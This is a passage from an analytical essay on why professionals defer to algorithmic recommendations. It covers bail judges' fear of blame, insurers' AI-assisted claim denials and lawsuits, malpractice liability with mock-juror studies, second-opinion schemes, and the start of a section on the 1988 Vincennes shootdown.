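Every doctor would judge the same kinds of written cases with the system off, at the start and then once a year. Some cases, such as a competent patient refusing treatment, would have widely accepted answers. Others would come in pairs that differ in one morally important fact, to test whether the doctor notices it. For cases without an accepted answer, assessors who did not know which hospital a doctor came from would grade her reasons, not her conclusion. The researchers would also plant some bad recommendations to see whether doctors could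 still catch them.

The study would need many doctors to detect a real fall of five percentage points, because a doctor who usually gets 80% of settled cases right would see her score vary by about six points from one set of 40 cases to the next through chance alone. If Vallor is right, doctors who see the recommendation first will fall behind those who never see one. If recording a decision first prevents that, hospitals could protect their doctors' judgement by showing the recommendation only after the doctor has recorded a decision.

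Any doctors whose scores had fallen would then work without recommendations for a few months and retake the test. A quick recovery would suggest that they had stopped paying attention, which regular practice with the system off could prevent. If their scores stayed low, hospitals would have a much stronger reason to withhold recommendations from trainees until they had learned to decide without them.

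## How courts, agencies and insurers reward following the machine

Professionals who have kept all their skill may still follow a machine because it is safer for them. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, the judge can point to the program's advice if she followed it, but she will have to explain herself if she went against it. Courts, agencies and employers can therefore get people to defer to a machine without changing what anyone believes about the case.

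### What a mistake costs the judge

Suppose a bail judge thinks a defendant has a probability p of missing court or being arrested again if she releases him. Let c be what this would cost her in criticism, bad publicity or a lost election. Let b be the benefit to her of releasing him, such as avoiding complaints that she jailed someone needlessly. She releases him when

p × c < b,

or in other words when p is below b / c. With b = 1 and c = 10, her limit is 0.10. If the legislature then recommends release, it takes some of the blame when things go wrong. Suppose this removes 30% of her cost, so that c falls to 7. Her limit rises to 1/7, or about 0.14. A recommendation to detain could have the opposite effect, because releasing someone against advice looks worse than releasing him without any.

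| Advice | Cost of a bad outcome (c) | Highest risk she accepts | Defendant with 9% risk | Defendant with 12% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.10 | Released | Detained |
| Release | 7 | 0.14 | Released | Released |
| Detain | 13 | 0.08 | Detained | Detained |

These numbers are invented. The judge's estimate of each defendant's risk is the same in every row, and only her exposure to blame changes.

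The formula resembles the earlier one for withdrawing life support, but it weighs consequences for the judge instead of harm to the patient. Those consequences may be a poor guide to the harm her decisions do. In *Who decides?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) points out that a mistake is visible only when the judge is lenient, so a judge who mainly wants to avoid blame will jail too many people.

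### The Kentucky experiment

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tests a fuller version of this model on the Kentucky bail reform of June 2011. The reform is useful because judges could already hear a risk prediction before they started getting recommendations.

Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could also give the defendant's risk level, which came from a twelve-question checklist worth up to 24 points. A score of up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The judge heard the level but not the score, and decided in a few minutes whether to require money for release.

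The new law kept the same checklist but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" was enough.

The cutoff of 14 was a value judgement by the legislature. About 90% of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4.

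Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from a base of 31%, by 15 percentage points more than among high-risk defendants. This is much more than the four-point rise in releases that Megan Stevenson found in her 2018 study of the same reform. The two figures probably differ because Albright counts judges' first bail decisions while Stevenson counts releases, and many defendants who are given money bail pay it and go home.

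She then compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff, who had almost the same risk but different advice. Before the law, those just below the cutoff were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because officers called them "moderate" rather than "high" risk and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The increase of 6.2 points is her first estimate of the recommendation's effect. Only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff avoided money bail, so this is a rise of about 40%.

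But the law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges hearing the prediction more often. Albright estimated how much by using the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Being labelled low risk made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges reacted to the label in the same way before and after the law when they heard it, they heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9 ≈ 0.8).

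Only the other 20% of cases could then distort the estimate. At the higher cutoff, the effect of the label can be at most 6.5 / 0.8 ≈ 8.1 points, which would mean that it explained the whole gap before the law. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between

6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1 ≈ 4.6 points and 6.2 points,

which is a rise of about 30% to 40% in lenient decisions for these marginal cases.

The true range is wider, because the calculation treats each estimate as exact. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the change from 7.9 to 9.9 points was not statistically significant, so the 80% could be quite inaccurate.

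Her other check doesn't depend on that figure. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Any judge could see without a label that they were low risk, so judges probably learned little or nothing about them from the recommendation. Yet the share who avoided money bail, which was 66% before the law, rose by about 15 points afterwards.

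### Blame and its rivals

Judges who already knew the prediction still changed their decisions when they were given a recommendation, so the recommendation did more than pass on the prediction. Albright thinks the reason is blame. After the law, she told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

Her direct evidence for this is anecdotal. New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to, but a judge who has no choice is a poor example of one who takes advice. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for someone who went on to kill, partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. The Milwaukee case is closer to the model's third row.

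Several other explanations fit the Kentucky figures. For example, the law may have changed what judges thought "moderate risk" meant. They heard only a label without a percentage, so a judge could have reasoned that if the legislature wanted these people released, they were probably safer than she had assumed. This is less plausible for first-time misdemeanour defendants, whom judges must have considered fairly safe already.

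Judges may also have accepted that an elected legislature is entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear. A judge who thought so would have released more people even if nobody could ever have blamed her. Or judges may have found it easier to go along with the default than to give even a short reason. The data don't separate these motives from fear of blame, because all of them predict more lenient decisions below the cutoff and no change above it.

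The law was also about 150 pages long and changed more than bail, for instance by requiring police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out, and her comparison with high-risk defendants removes any effect that was the same for all defendants.

Albright seems to have become more cautious about the mechanism. In the April 2025 version of her abstract, she writes that the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes. In another version, on the bank's website, she refers to "the cost of certain decisions" and says that algorithms can work through preferences as well as predictions. This broader wording fits the evidence better because it allows that a judge may have come to agree with the legislature.

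If blame is the right explanation, the recommendation was a moral buffer, but not obviously a harmful one. Bail judges are blamed almost entirely for releasing defendants who then commit crimes, so a judge with some protection from blame may pay more attention to the defendant and less to her own reputation. Critics tend to assume the opposite, that professionals decide more carefully when they are exposed to blame. The protection doesn't make the judge less responsible, because she could still refuse the advice with a few words on the phone.

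### Judges before an election

Having to face voters also changes what judges stand to lose from a decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares bail judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with colleagues who were not. Its online appendix covers 38,953 hearings and 55 judges, 17 of them up for re-election. The two groups had very similar cases, and the algorithm recommended detention in 20% of each group's cases.

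Just before the election, the judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards, their release decisions went back to normal. Pretrial misconduct barely changed, so there is little sign that the extra detentions protected the public.

Defendants don't become more dangerous because a judge is running for office, so her estimates of their risk probably didn't change and then change back. A rise in c explains the pattern better. If c went from 10 to 15 during a campaign, the judge's limit would fall from 0.10 to about 0.07.

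But this would make a judge stricter even if she had never seen a score, and the defendants she began to detain would mostly be those the algorithm rates as high risk. The study is good evidence that public scrutiny moves judges towards harsh advice, but weaker evidence that they were using the advice to protect themselves from blame. To show that, researchers would need to compare them with judges who faced a similar election without an algorithm.

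The election finding also complicates the idea that more accountability would prevent deference, because these judges were more answerable to the public than usual and deferred more.

### Making disagreement expensive

Institutions can also make it harder to override a system than to follow it. In Allegheny County, child-welfare screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case without an investigation. At ICE, supervisors could overrule officers who departed from a recommendation to detain.

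A UK Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases recommends the next case or action for officials to consider. The *Guardian* reported in November 2024, from documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons, while those who accepted one only had to click a button. The Home Office described the tool as a rules-based aid to managing work and said that officials reviewed every recommendation on its merits. Both accounts could be true, since an official can review a case properly and still need longer to record a rejection than an acceptance.

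Suppose a caseworker handles 40 cases a day and disagrees with the tool about ten of them. If each override takes an extra ten minutes, acting on her own judgement every time costs her an hour and forty minutes. She will probably save her overrides for the cases she feels strongest about and let the others go. Her manager then sees few overrides and may conclude that the tool is nearly always right. (These numbers are invented too.)

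Allegheny County's screeners often resisted this pressure, but they had heard the phone call themselves and could give a supervisor specific reasons for disagreeing with the tool. An official who has seen only the file the tool used has fewer such reasons to give.

Asking officials to explain why they overrode a system is sensible, and their written reasons help designers find faults. But it is a problem to ask only officials who disagree with the system. An agency could also require explanations for a random sample of acceptances. This would take some time, but officials who might have to defend either decision would have less reason to prefer the system's recommendation.

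### Targets and the UnitedHealth lawsuit

An employer can go further and judge staff by how closely their results match the machine's. Critics accuse naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, of doing this. The company manages nursing-home and rehabilitation stays for older Americans whose Medicare benefits come through private insurers. Its program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

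HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, a newsletter article critical of insurers, says internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* credits the finding about the 1% target to an investigation by the health news site STAT. No court has ruled on whether the company used the program this way.

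On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target was an average over many patients, staff could balance a long stay against a short one, but an employee who thought the program was generally too strict would still miss the target.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict program decides anyone's coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that only physicians can deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the program. NaviHealth has about 122 of these physicians and about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. UnitedHealth describes the program as a way to plan a patient's discharge, for example by arranging help at home in time.

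Even on this account, the projection could affect who loses coverage. The company says coordinators use it to help set review dates for a patient's stay but remain responsible for the schedule. At a review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the patient to a physician, who may end coverage. A coordinator with a target to meet would have a reason to schedule the review near the projected discharge date and, when unsure, to refer the patient. The physician might then decide independently, but on a case that would otherwise have come up a week later.

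The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used nH Predict in place of doctors and that the program has a 90% error rate.

That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs themselves say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 9,980 denials, so they might be mostly right or mostly wrong. Still, a company that loses nine in ten appeals has good reason to check some of them.

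In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) then required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how much it expected to save, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff. The court did not decide whether the program was used to make coverage decisions.

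The order also cites a 2024 report by US Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after naviHealth took over in 2019. NaviHealth brought its own reviewers and procedures along with its software, so the finding doesn't show how much of the increase the software caused.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to proceed as a class action, and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

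### Signing denials in batches

Cigna's system, PxDx, is much simpler than nH Predict and makes no prediction. It checks each claim against a list of the tests and procedures the company accepts for each diagnosis, and flags any mismatch. A company doctor then signs the denial.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records and signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one of them said.

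Cigna had a financial reason to deny claims quickly. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves, so the company had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. PxDx let it deny claims at almost no cost. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Every month, it sent its doctors a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

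If the former employees are right, these doctors had nothing to compare the machine's output with and no time to look, so it would be misleading to say that they trusted it too much. Retraining them to be more sceptical would achieve little, because the company had arranged the work so that scepticism had no use. The doctors still signed statements that care was not medically necessary, and can be asked why they agreed to do so. But most of the responsibility belongs to the employer that set up the process and counted the signatures.

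Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that PxDx exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it is "incorrect" to say doctors reject claims without examining them, and that reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is denied care. It later said the report was "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's, a trade publication. In court, the company argued that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Ron Howrigon, a former executive, found the explanation about speed unconvincing because Cigna had been paying these claims before.

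A US House committee asked Cigna for documents in May 2023, as ProPublica reported at the time, and patients sued that July. The case continued after the judge ruled partly for Cigna. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were also giving evidence for a second class action in Connecticut, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On October 30, the plaintiffs asked the California court to approve a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Cigna's reply is due in January 2027 under the timetable both sides proposed. No court has yet decided whether the denials were lawful.

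### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California responded to such cases with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The law bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision, after considering the patient's medical history and the recommendation of the provider who requested the treatment.

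Requiring reviewers to consider each patient's history matters more than requiring a doctor to make the decision, because a reviewer who really considers each history cannot deny 50 claims in ten seconds. ProPublica noted that many states already required company doctors to review claims before rejecting them on medical grounds, and a doctor signed every PxDx denial. A former Cigna official said the company's lawyers had approved the plan. If the reports are accurate, the rule that a doctor must decide had added little more than a signature.

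No one seems to have studied yet whether SB 1120 has changed how long reviewers spend on a claim or how often they disagree with the software. The law probably does nothing for patients like Lokken, even in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for private Medicare plans.

The law also regulates reviewers' decisions more directly than their incentives. A reviewer may be legally required to consider every patient's history while her employer still counts how many cases she closes each month. To find out whether the legal duty or the case count has more influence, California could require insurers to report how long reviewers spend on each denial, how often they reject the software's result, and any staff targets based on speed or agreement with the software.

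## How malpractice law affects whether doctors follow machine advice

A treating doctor, unlike an insurer's reviewer, also has to consider that the patient might sue her. American and English courts compare her actions with a standard of care, roughly what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Even a fatal mistake doesn't make her liable if a reasonable doctor might have made it too. The patient or the patient's family also has to show that the poor care caused the harm.

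Courts differ in how they decide what is reasonable. American courts traditionally looked at custom, meaning what other doctors normally do. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) reports that by 2009 almost half the states had moved to a test of what doctors reasonably ought to do. Under that test, a court can find a practice negligent even if the whole profession follows it. In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did and that opinion has a logical basis. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) traces these two requirements to the cases of *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997).

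### Standard and unusual advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what the standard of care meant for a doctor with an AI adviser. They imagined a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consults an AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, later turned this into an experiment in which the standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the AI recommended either that or 4,500 mg. On Price and colleagues' account of the law, the cases come out like this:

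| The AI's advice | What the doctor does | Dose given | If the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Follows it | Standard | Probably not liable |
| Standard | Overrides it | Unusual | Probably liable |
| Unusual | Follows it | Unusual | Probably liable |
| Unusual | Overrides it | Standard | Probably not liable |

In all four cases, the patient has grounds to sue only if she is harmed, and her claim then depends only on the dose, whatever the AI advised.

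This can give the doctor a reason to choose the worse treatment. Her risk of being held liable is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance that a court blames her for it. Suppose the standard dose would harm 30% of patients like this one and the unusual dose only 20%. Suppose also that courts blame doctors for 2% of the harms that follow standard treatment and 40% of those that follow unusual treatment. Her risk is then

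0.3 × 0.02 = 0.6% with the standard dose, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% with the unusual one.

The figures, though invented, show why Price and colleagues thought the safest way to use AI was to confirm what a doctor would have done anyway. According to Radiology Business, they worried that this would waste much of the technology's potential. A system that only confirms standard care can't improve on it, though it can catch a doctor's lapses.

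They predicted, in a passage that HealthExec quotes, that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice. In October 2025, Gerke still thought that using AI for confirmation was the safest course "for now", according to Medical Economics (2025).

### When overriding becomes the risky choice

Froomkin and colleagues worried more about what would happen after the law changed. They argued that once machines are clearly better than doctors at a particular kind of diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use them. Courts have done this with other technology. They began requiring X-rays for suspected fractures very soon after X-rays became available, and automated defibrillators became standard for first responders about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. In 1974, a court in Washington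 State held eye doctors liable for not giving a cheap glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although their profession didn't routinely give it to people that young.

AI could spread faster than technologies that require an expensive machine, because a hospital can send its scans to a program running elsewhere. The courts could also move too early, as they did with electronic monitoring of babies during labour. Initial studies suggested that monitoring would halve deaths and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those findings, but the malpractice verdicts continued.

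A doctor who overrides a machine with a better record than her own would then take what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk". In the chemotherapy example, the two rates of blame would swap if courts began treating the AI's advice as the standard. Following the unusual advice would carry a risk of 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4%, and overriding it would carry a risk of 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%.

The rest of the slippery-slope argument is mostly about money. At first, a hospital pays for both the machine and the doctors who check it. To save money, it employs fewer doctors and gives each of them more cases, until they can do little more than notice absurd results. But the doctors' liability stays the same, which makes them "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they barely control. Eventually the hospital may remove the doctors altogether. New medical records would then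 mostly contain the results of the machine's own decisions, and nobody would have the evidence to correct the machine.

Each step in this slippery-slope argument has a plausible cause, which is not true of many such arguments. But even on this account, overriding the machine is not always negligent. Froomkin and colleagues say that a doctor who believes the machine's diagnosis is wrong has a duty to step in, and that following a ludicrous one could be gross negligence. Cases are harder when the machine's answer is plausible and the doctor still disagrees.

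### How far the law has moved

The diagnostic results Microsoft announced in October 2026 look like the superiority Froomkin and colleagues imagined, at least in simulated cases. But accuracy alone doesn't seem to have created a duty to follow AI recommendations. Berz, writing before those results but aware of similar ones from Microsoft in 2025, concludes that doctors in England have no general duty to do so. The review *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) still describes liability for failing to use AI as an emerging argument.

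Berz thinks such a duty could arise if a regulator has approved the tool, the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave a particular result, and the tool has been endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes guidance on treatment in England. A doctor who then departed from the advice would have to give a reason beyond mere unease, for example that the patient was unlike those the tool was designed for. Professional bodies have begun to endorse particular tools, as NICE did in its 2024 guidance on AI software for stroke. Microsoft's simulated cases would not meet these conditions by themselves.

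Her main argument against Froomkin and colleagues is that negligence law concerns a particular doctor and patient, while a machine's record is an average. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in the case, and it may do badly with kinds of patients that are rare in its training data. That is a good reason to let doctors explain their overrides, but a weaker reason to presume they were right, because doctors, like bail judges, often can't tell whether they are better than average. If nothing distinguishes a patient from the others, the average is also the best evidence the doctor has.

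### What mock jurors decide

In the United States, the standard of care partly depends on what jurors think is reasonable, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors' decisions. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed answers from the 1,356 who remained after comprehension checks and other exclusions. Each person read one of the four versions of the chemotherapy story, all of which ended in harm, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

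Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans in 2023. They also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. They used an experiment because there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study.

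| Advice and decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Unusual, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual, overridden | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard, overridden | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

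People gave doctors credit for following the AI as well as for giving standard treatment. If jurors cared only about standard treatment, as Price and colleagues' account of the law suggests, the first and third rows would have the highest ratings. But the Americans in 2020 rated doctors who overrode unusual advice and gave the standard dose slightly lower than doctors who followed such advice, and the later groups rated the two about the same.

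The effect seems to have weakened, however. Averaged over both kinds of advice, following the AI raised a doctor's rating by about 1.2 points in 2020 but by 0.4 points among the Americans in 2023. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. These figures don't support that prediction, though the two studies worded the question slightly differently and both predate the most capable systems.

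A rating also may not match a verdict, because real jurors would hear from experts on both sides, who could explain what five times the normal dose of a chemotherapy drug might do. But most malpractice cases settle, and lawyers negotiate partly by guessing what a jury would decide, so jurors' instincts also affect cases that never reach trial.

The effect looks larger when a doctor misses something the machine found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when told nothing about AI, 50% when told that an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when told that the AI had found it.

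Jurors see only the cases where the radiologist was wrong. Berz's figures for a screening test show how misleading this can be. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 90% of cancers but also flags 9% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, it flags nine with cancer and about 89 without. If an AI had these error rates, a radiologist would be right to dismiss about nine flags in ten, but a jury would hear only about a flag she was wrong to dismiss.

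Telling jurors about the AI's errors seems to help the doctor. In cases where the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when they learned how often its negative results were wrong. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume that AI is "magic and gets everything perfect".

Whether a doctor reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how jurors judge a missed diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors, which the same research group published in March 2026. In the case they judged, a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI flagged. Nearly 75% of the jurors thought she had failed in her duty when she read the scan only once, after seeing the flag. That fell to 53% when she read it both before and after seeing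 the flag, even though she missed the bleed both times.

Encouragingly, the practice jurors preferred is also the one most likely to preserve a doctor's own judgement. A hospital that makes radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's result would maintain their skills and give them a better legal defence, but it would have to pay for the extra reading time.

### Being asked to know when the machine is wrong

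Doctors complain that they can be blamed whichever way they decide. Juries judge a radiologist more harshly for dismissing a correct AI flag than for missing the same finding without AI. But Berz says a doctor may also be negligent if she follows a wrong result, for instance if it conflicts with other evidence about the patient or the tool was never tested on patients like hers. To avoid both risks every time, she would have to know which of the machine's answers were wrong, and then she would have little need for it.

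The law officially requires reasonable care, not perfection. The complaint that doctors must be perfect more fairly describes how people judge with hindsight, which is how doctors expect to be judged. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist imagines trusting a machine's advice about a patient who then commits suicide, and concludes, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know."

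Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) describe a related dilemma in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, though their subject is moral accountability, not law. Either the doctor works out her own opinion in full, and the system adds little, or she accepts its advice blindly. Their example is AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

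In the same example, the system cannot record some of the ways a patient loses or retains fluid, so it may recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. She can catch this error without redoing the whole calculation if she knows what the system cannot record, and it is reasonable to expect her to know that if the hospital and the maker have told her.

Fear of liability can change what doctors do without changing what they believe. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of the 65 radiologists surveyed said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But doctors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* said that legal worries made it hard not to follow up what the AI flagged, and that false alarms could lead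 to invasive tests with their own complications. A doctor who protects herself by ordering a test she thinks unnecessary has still made her own judgement, so this differs from the moral crutch critics usually describe, but the patient undergoes the test anyway.

### Dividing the liability

Patients can in principle sue others besides the doctor. Froomkin and colleagues say that a hospital could be negligent for not using a better system, and that a maker could face claims for a defective product. Claims against makers are difficult, partly because it is unclear whether such a system is a good or a service and because it may behave unpredictably without being defective. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article, cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for an AI system's bad outcome and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer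 to share responsibility.

Doctors may be held liable for things they don't control. A hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads in an hour, and the system's developer decides how many false alarms to accept. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability is likely to influence hospitals and developers as well as doctors. If doctors pay all the damages, hospitals and developers have less reason to make the system safe.

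Froomkin and colleagues consider protecting doctors who override a machine's diagnosis. Under one proposal, an override would count as malpractice only if it was grossly negligent, but doctors could still be sued for failing to override a clearly wrong result. This would remove the fear of disagreeing with the machine, but it probably goes too far. Doctors would override more often, and some patients would lose a correct diagnosis and have no legal claim. Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which suggests that the harm to patients could be large.

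They prefer to define the standard of care as a machine plus meaningful review by a doctor. A doctor who overrode the machine would then have to defend her decision on the facts, as she would any other. They admit that this review would be expensive and that some patients might not be able to afford it. "Meaningful" is also vague, and they would leave courts to define it case by case. Until then, a hospital could claim that a few seconds per scan counted as meaningful review.

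Berz would move part of the burden to the institutions that approve and endorse these systems. But endorsement takes time, and her requirement that doctors can interpret each result could mean that a very accurate but opaque system never creates a duty to follow it, so patients might die because doctors were free to ignore it. She also concedes that explanations can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them.

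Berz's suggestion about evidence is easier to adopt. English courts sometimes draw conclusions against a party that should have kept records and didn't. In one case, an employer had not carried out required noise assessments, so the court viewed the employee's evidence about noise more favourably. She thinks courts could treat missing AI records the same way. This would put pressure on whoever controls the records, usually the hospital or the maker. It would not help a patient when the records are complete but don't explain the error.

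Habli and colleagues want developers and safety engineers included when people assess who is accountable, since they influence the system's advice and the doctor cannot. But the developer could blame the hospital for using the system on the wrong patients, and the hospital could blame the doctor for not noticing. A patient might then have to sue all three to find out who was at fault. It would be simpler to let her claim from the hospital, which could recover part of the money from the developer. However, a hospital that pays for every mistake might order its doctors to follow the machine whenever its record is better than theirs.

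### A second opinion and a third

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a procedure for disagreements between doctors and AI. According to Luxton's summary in *AI decision-support* (2022), the AI gives the doctor a second opinion, and if the two opinions differ, another doctor gives a third. A person always makes the final decision. The first doctor would therefore not have to choose alone between her own judgement and that of a machine with a better record.

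Whether it would improve decisions depends on how similar the two doctors' mistakes are. Suppose each doctor is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis 80% of the time and the machine 90% of the time, and that all their errors are unrelated. The first doctor and the machine agree and are right in 72% of cases, agree and are wrong in 2%, and disagree in the other 26%. If the third opinion settles the disagreements, the right answers come to

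0.72 + 0.26 × 0.8 ≈ 93%.

That is better than the machine alone. But doctors learn from the same textbooks and may be misled by the same symptoms. If the second doctor repeats half of the first doctor's mistakes but is still right 80% of the time overall, the total falls to 88%, which is slightly worse than following the machine every time. These numbers are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones before adopting the scheme.

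Berz objects that asking another doctor takes resources and may only add another subjective view. With the figures above, the hospital would need a second doctor for about a quarter of its cases, and one may not be available at night. She considers telling the patient about the disagreement instead, but doubts that patients can decide between a doctor and a machine when they can't assess either. Her doubt is justified when the dispute is about whether a scan shows a bleed, but less so when it is about treatment, because patients may know better than anyone which risks they are willing to take. Luxton's subtitle raises the prospect of "machine paternalism", and a scheme in which professionals settle every disagreement could leave the patient out entirely.

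The scheme also does nothing when the doctor and the machine agree. If she sees the machine's answer before forming her own, she may adopt its mistakes, and no second doctor will be called in. She therefore needs to record her opinion first, as the radiologists did when they read the scan twice. The second doctor can be sued too, so if she knows which opinion came from the machine, she has the same reason as the first doctor to side with it. A hospital could avoid this by showing her both opinions without telling her which is the machine's.

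## Machine advice in military targeting

A doctor who disagrees with a machine can sometimes consult a colleague, but an officer deciding whether to fire a missile may have less than a minute, and a mistake can kill hundreds of people. Cummings and other critics therefore rely on military cases, above all the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an airliner in 1988, and the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in Iraq. The official reviews suggest that only the Patriot crews deferred to a machine in the way the critics describe.

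### The *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. They shot it down about seven minutes after it appeared on their radar, killing all 290 people on board.

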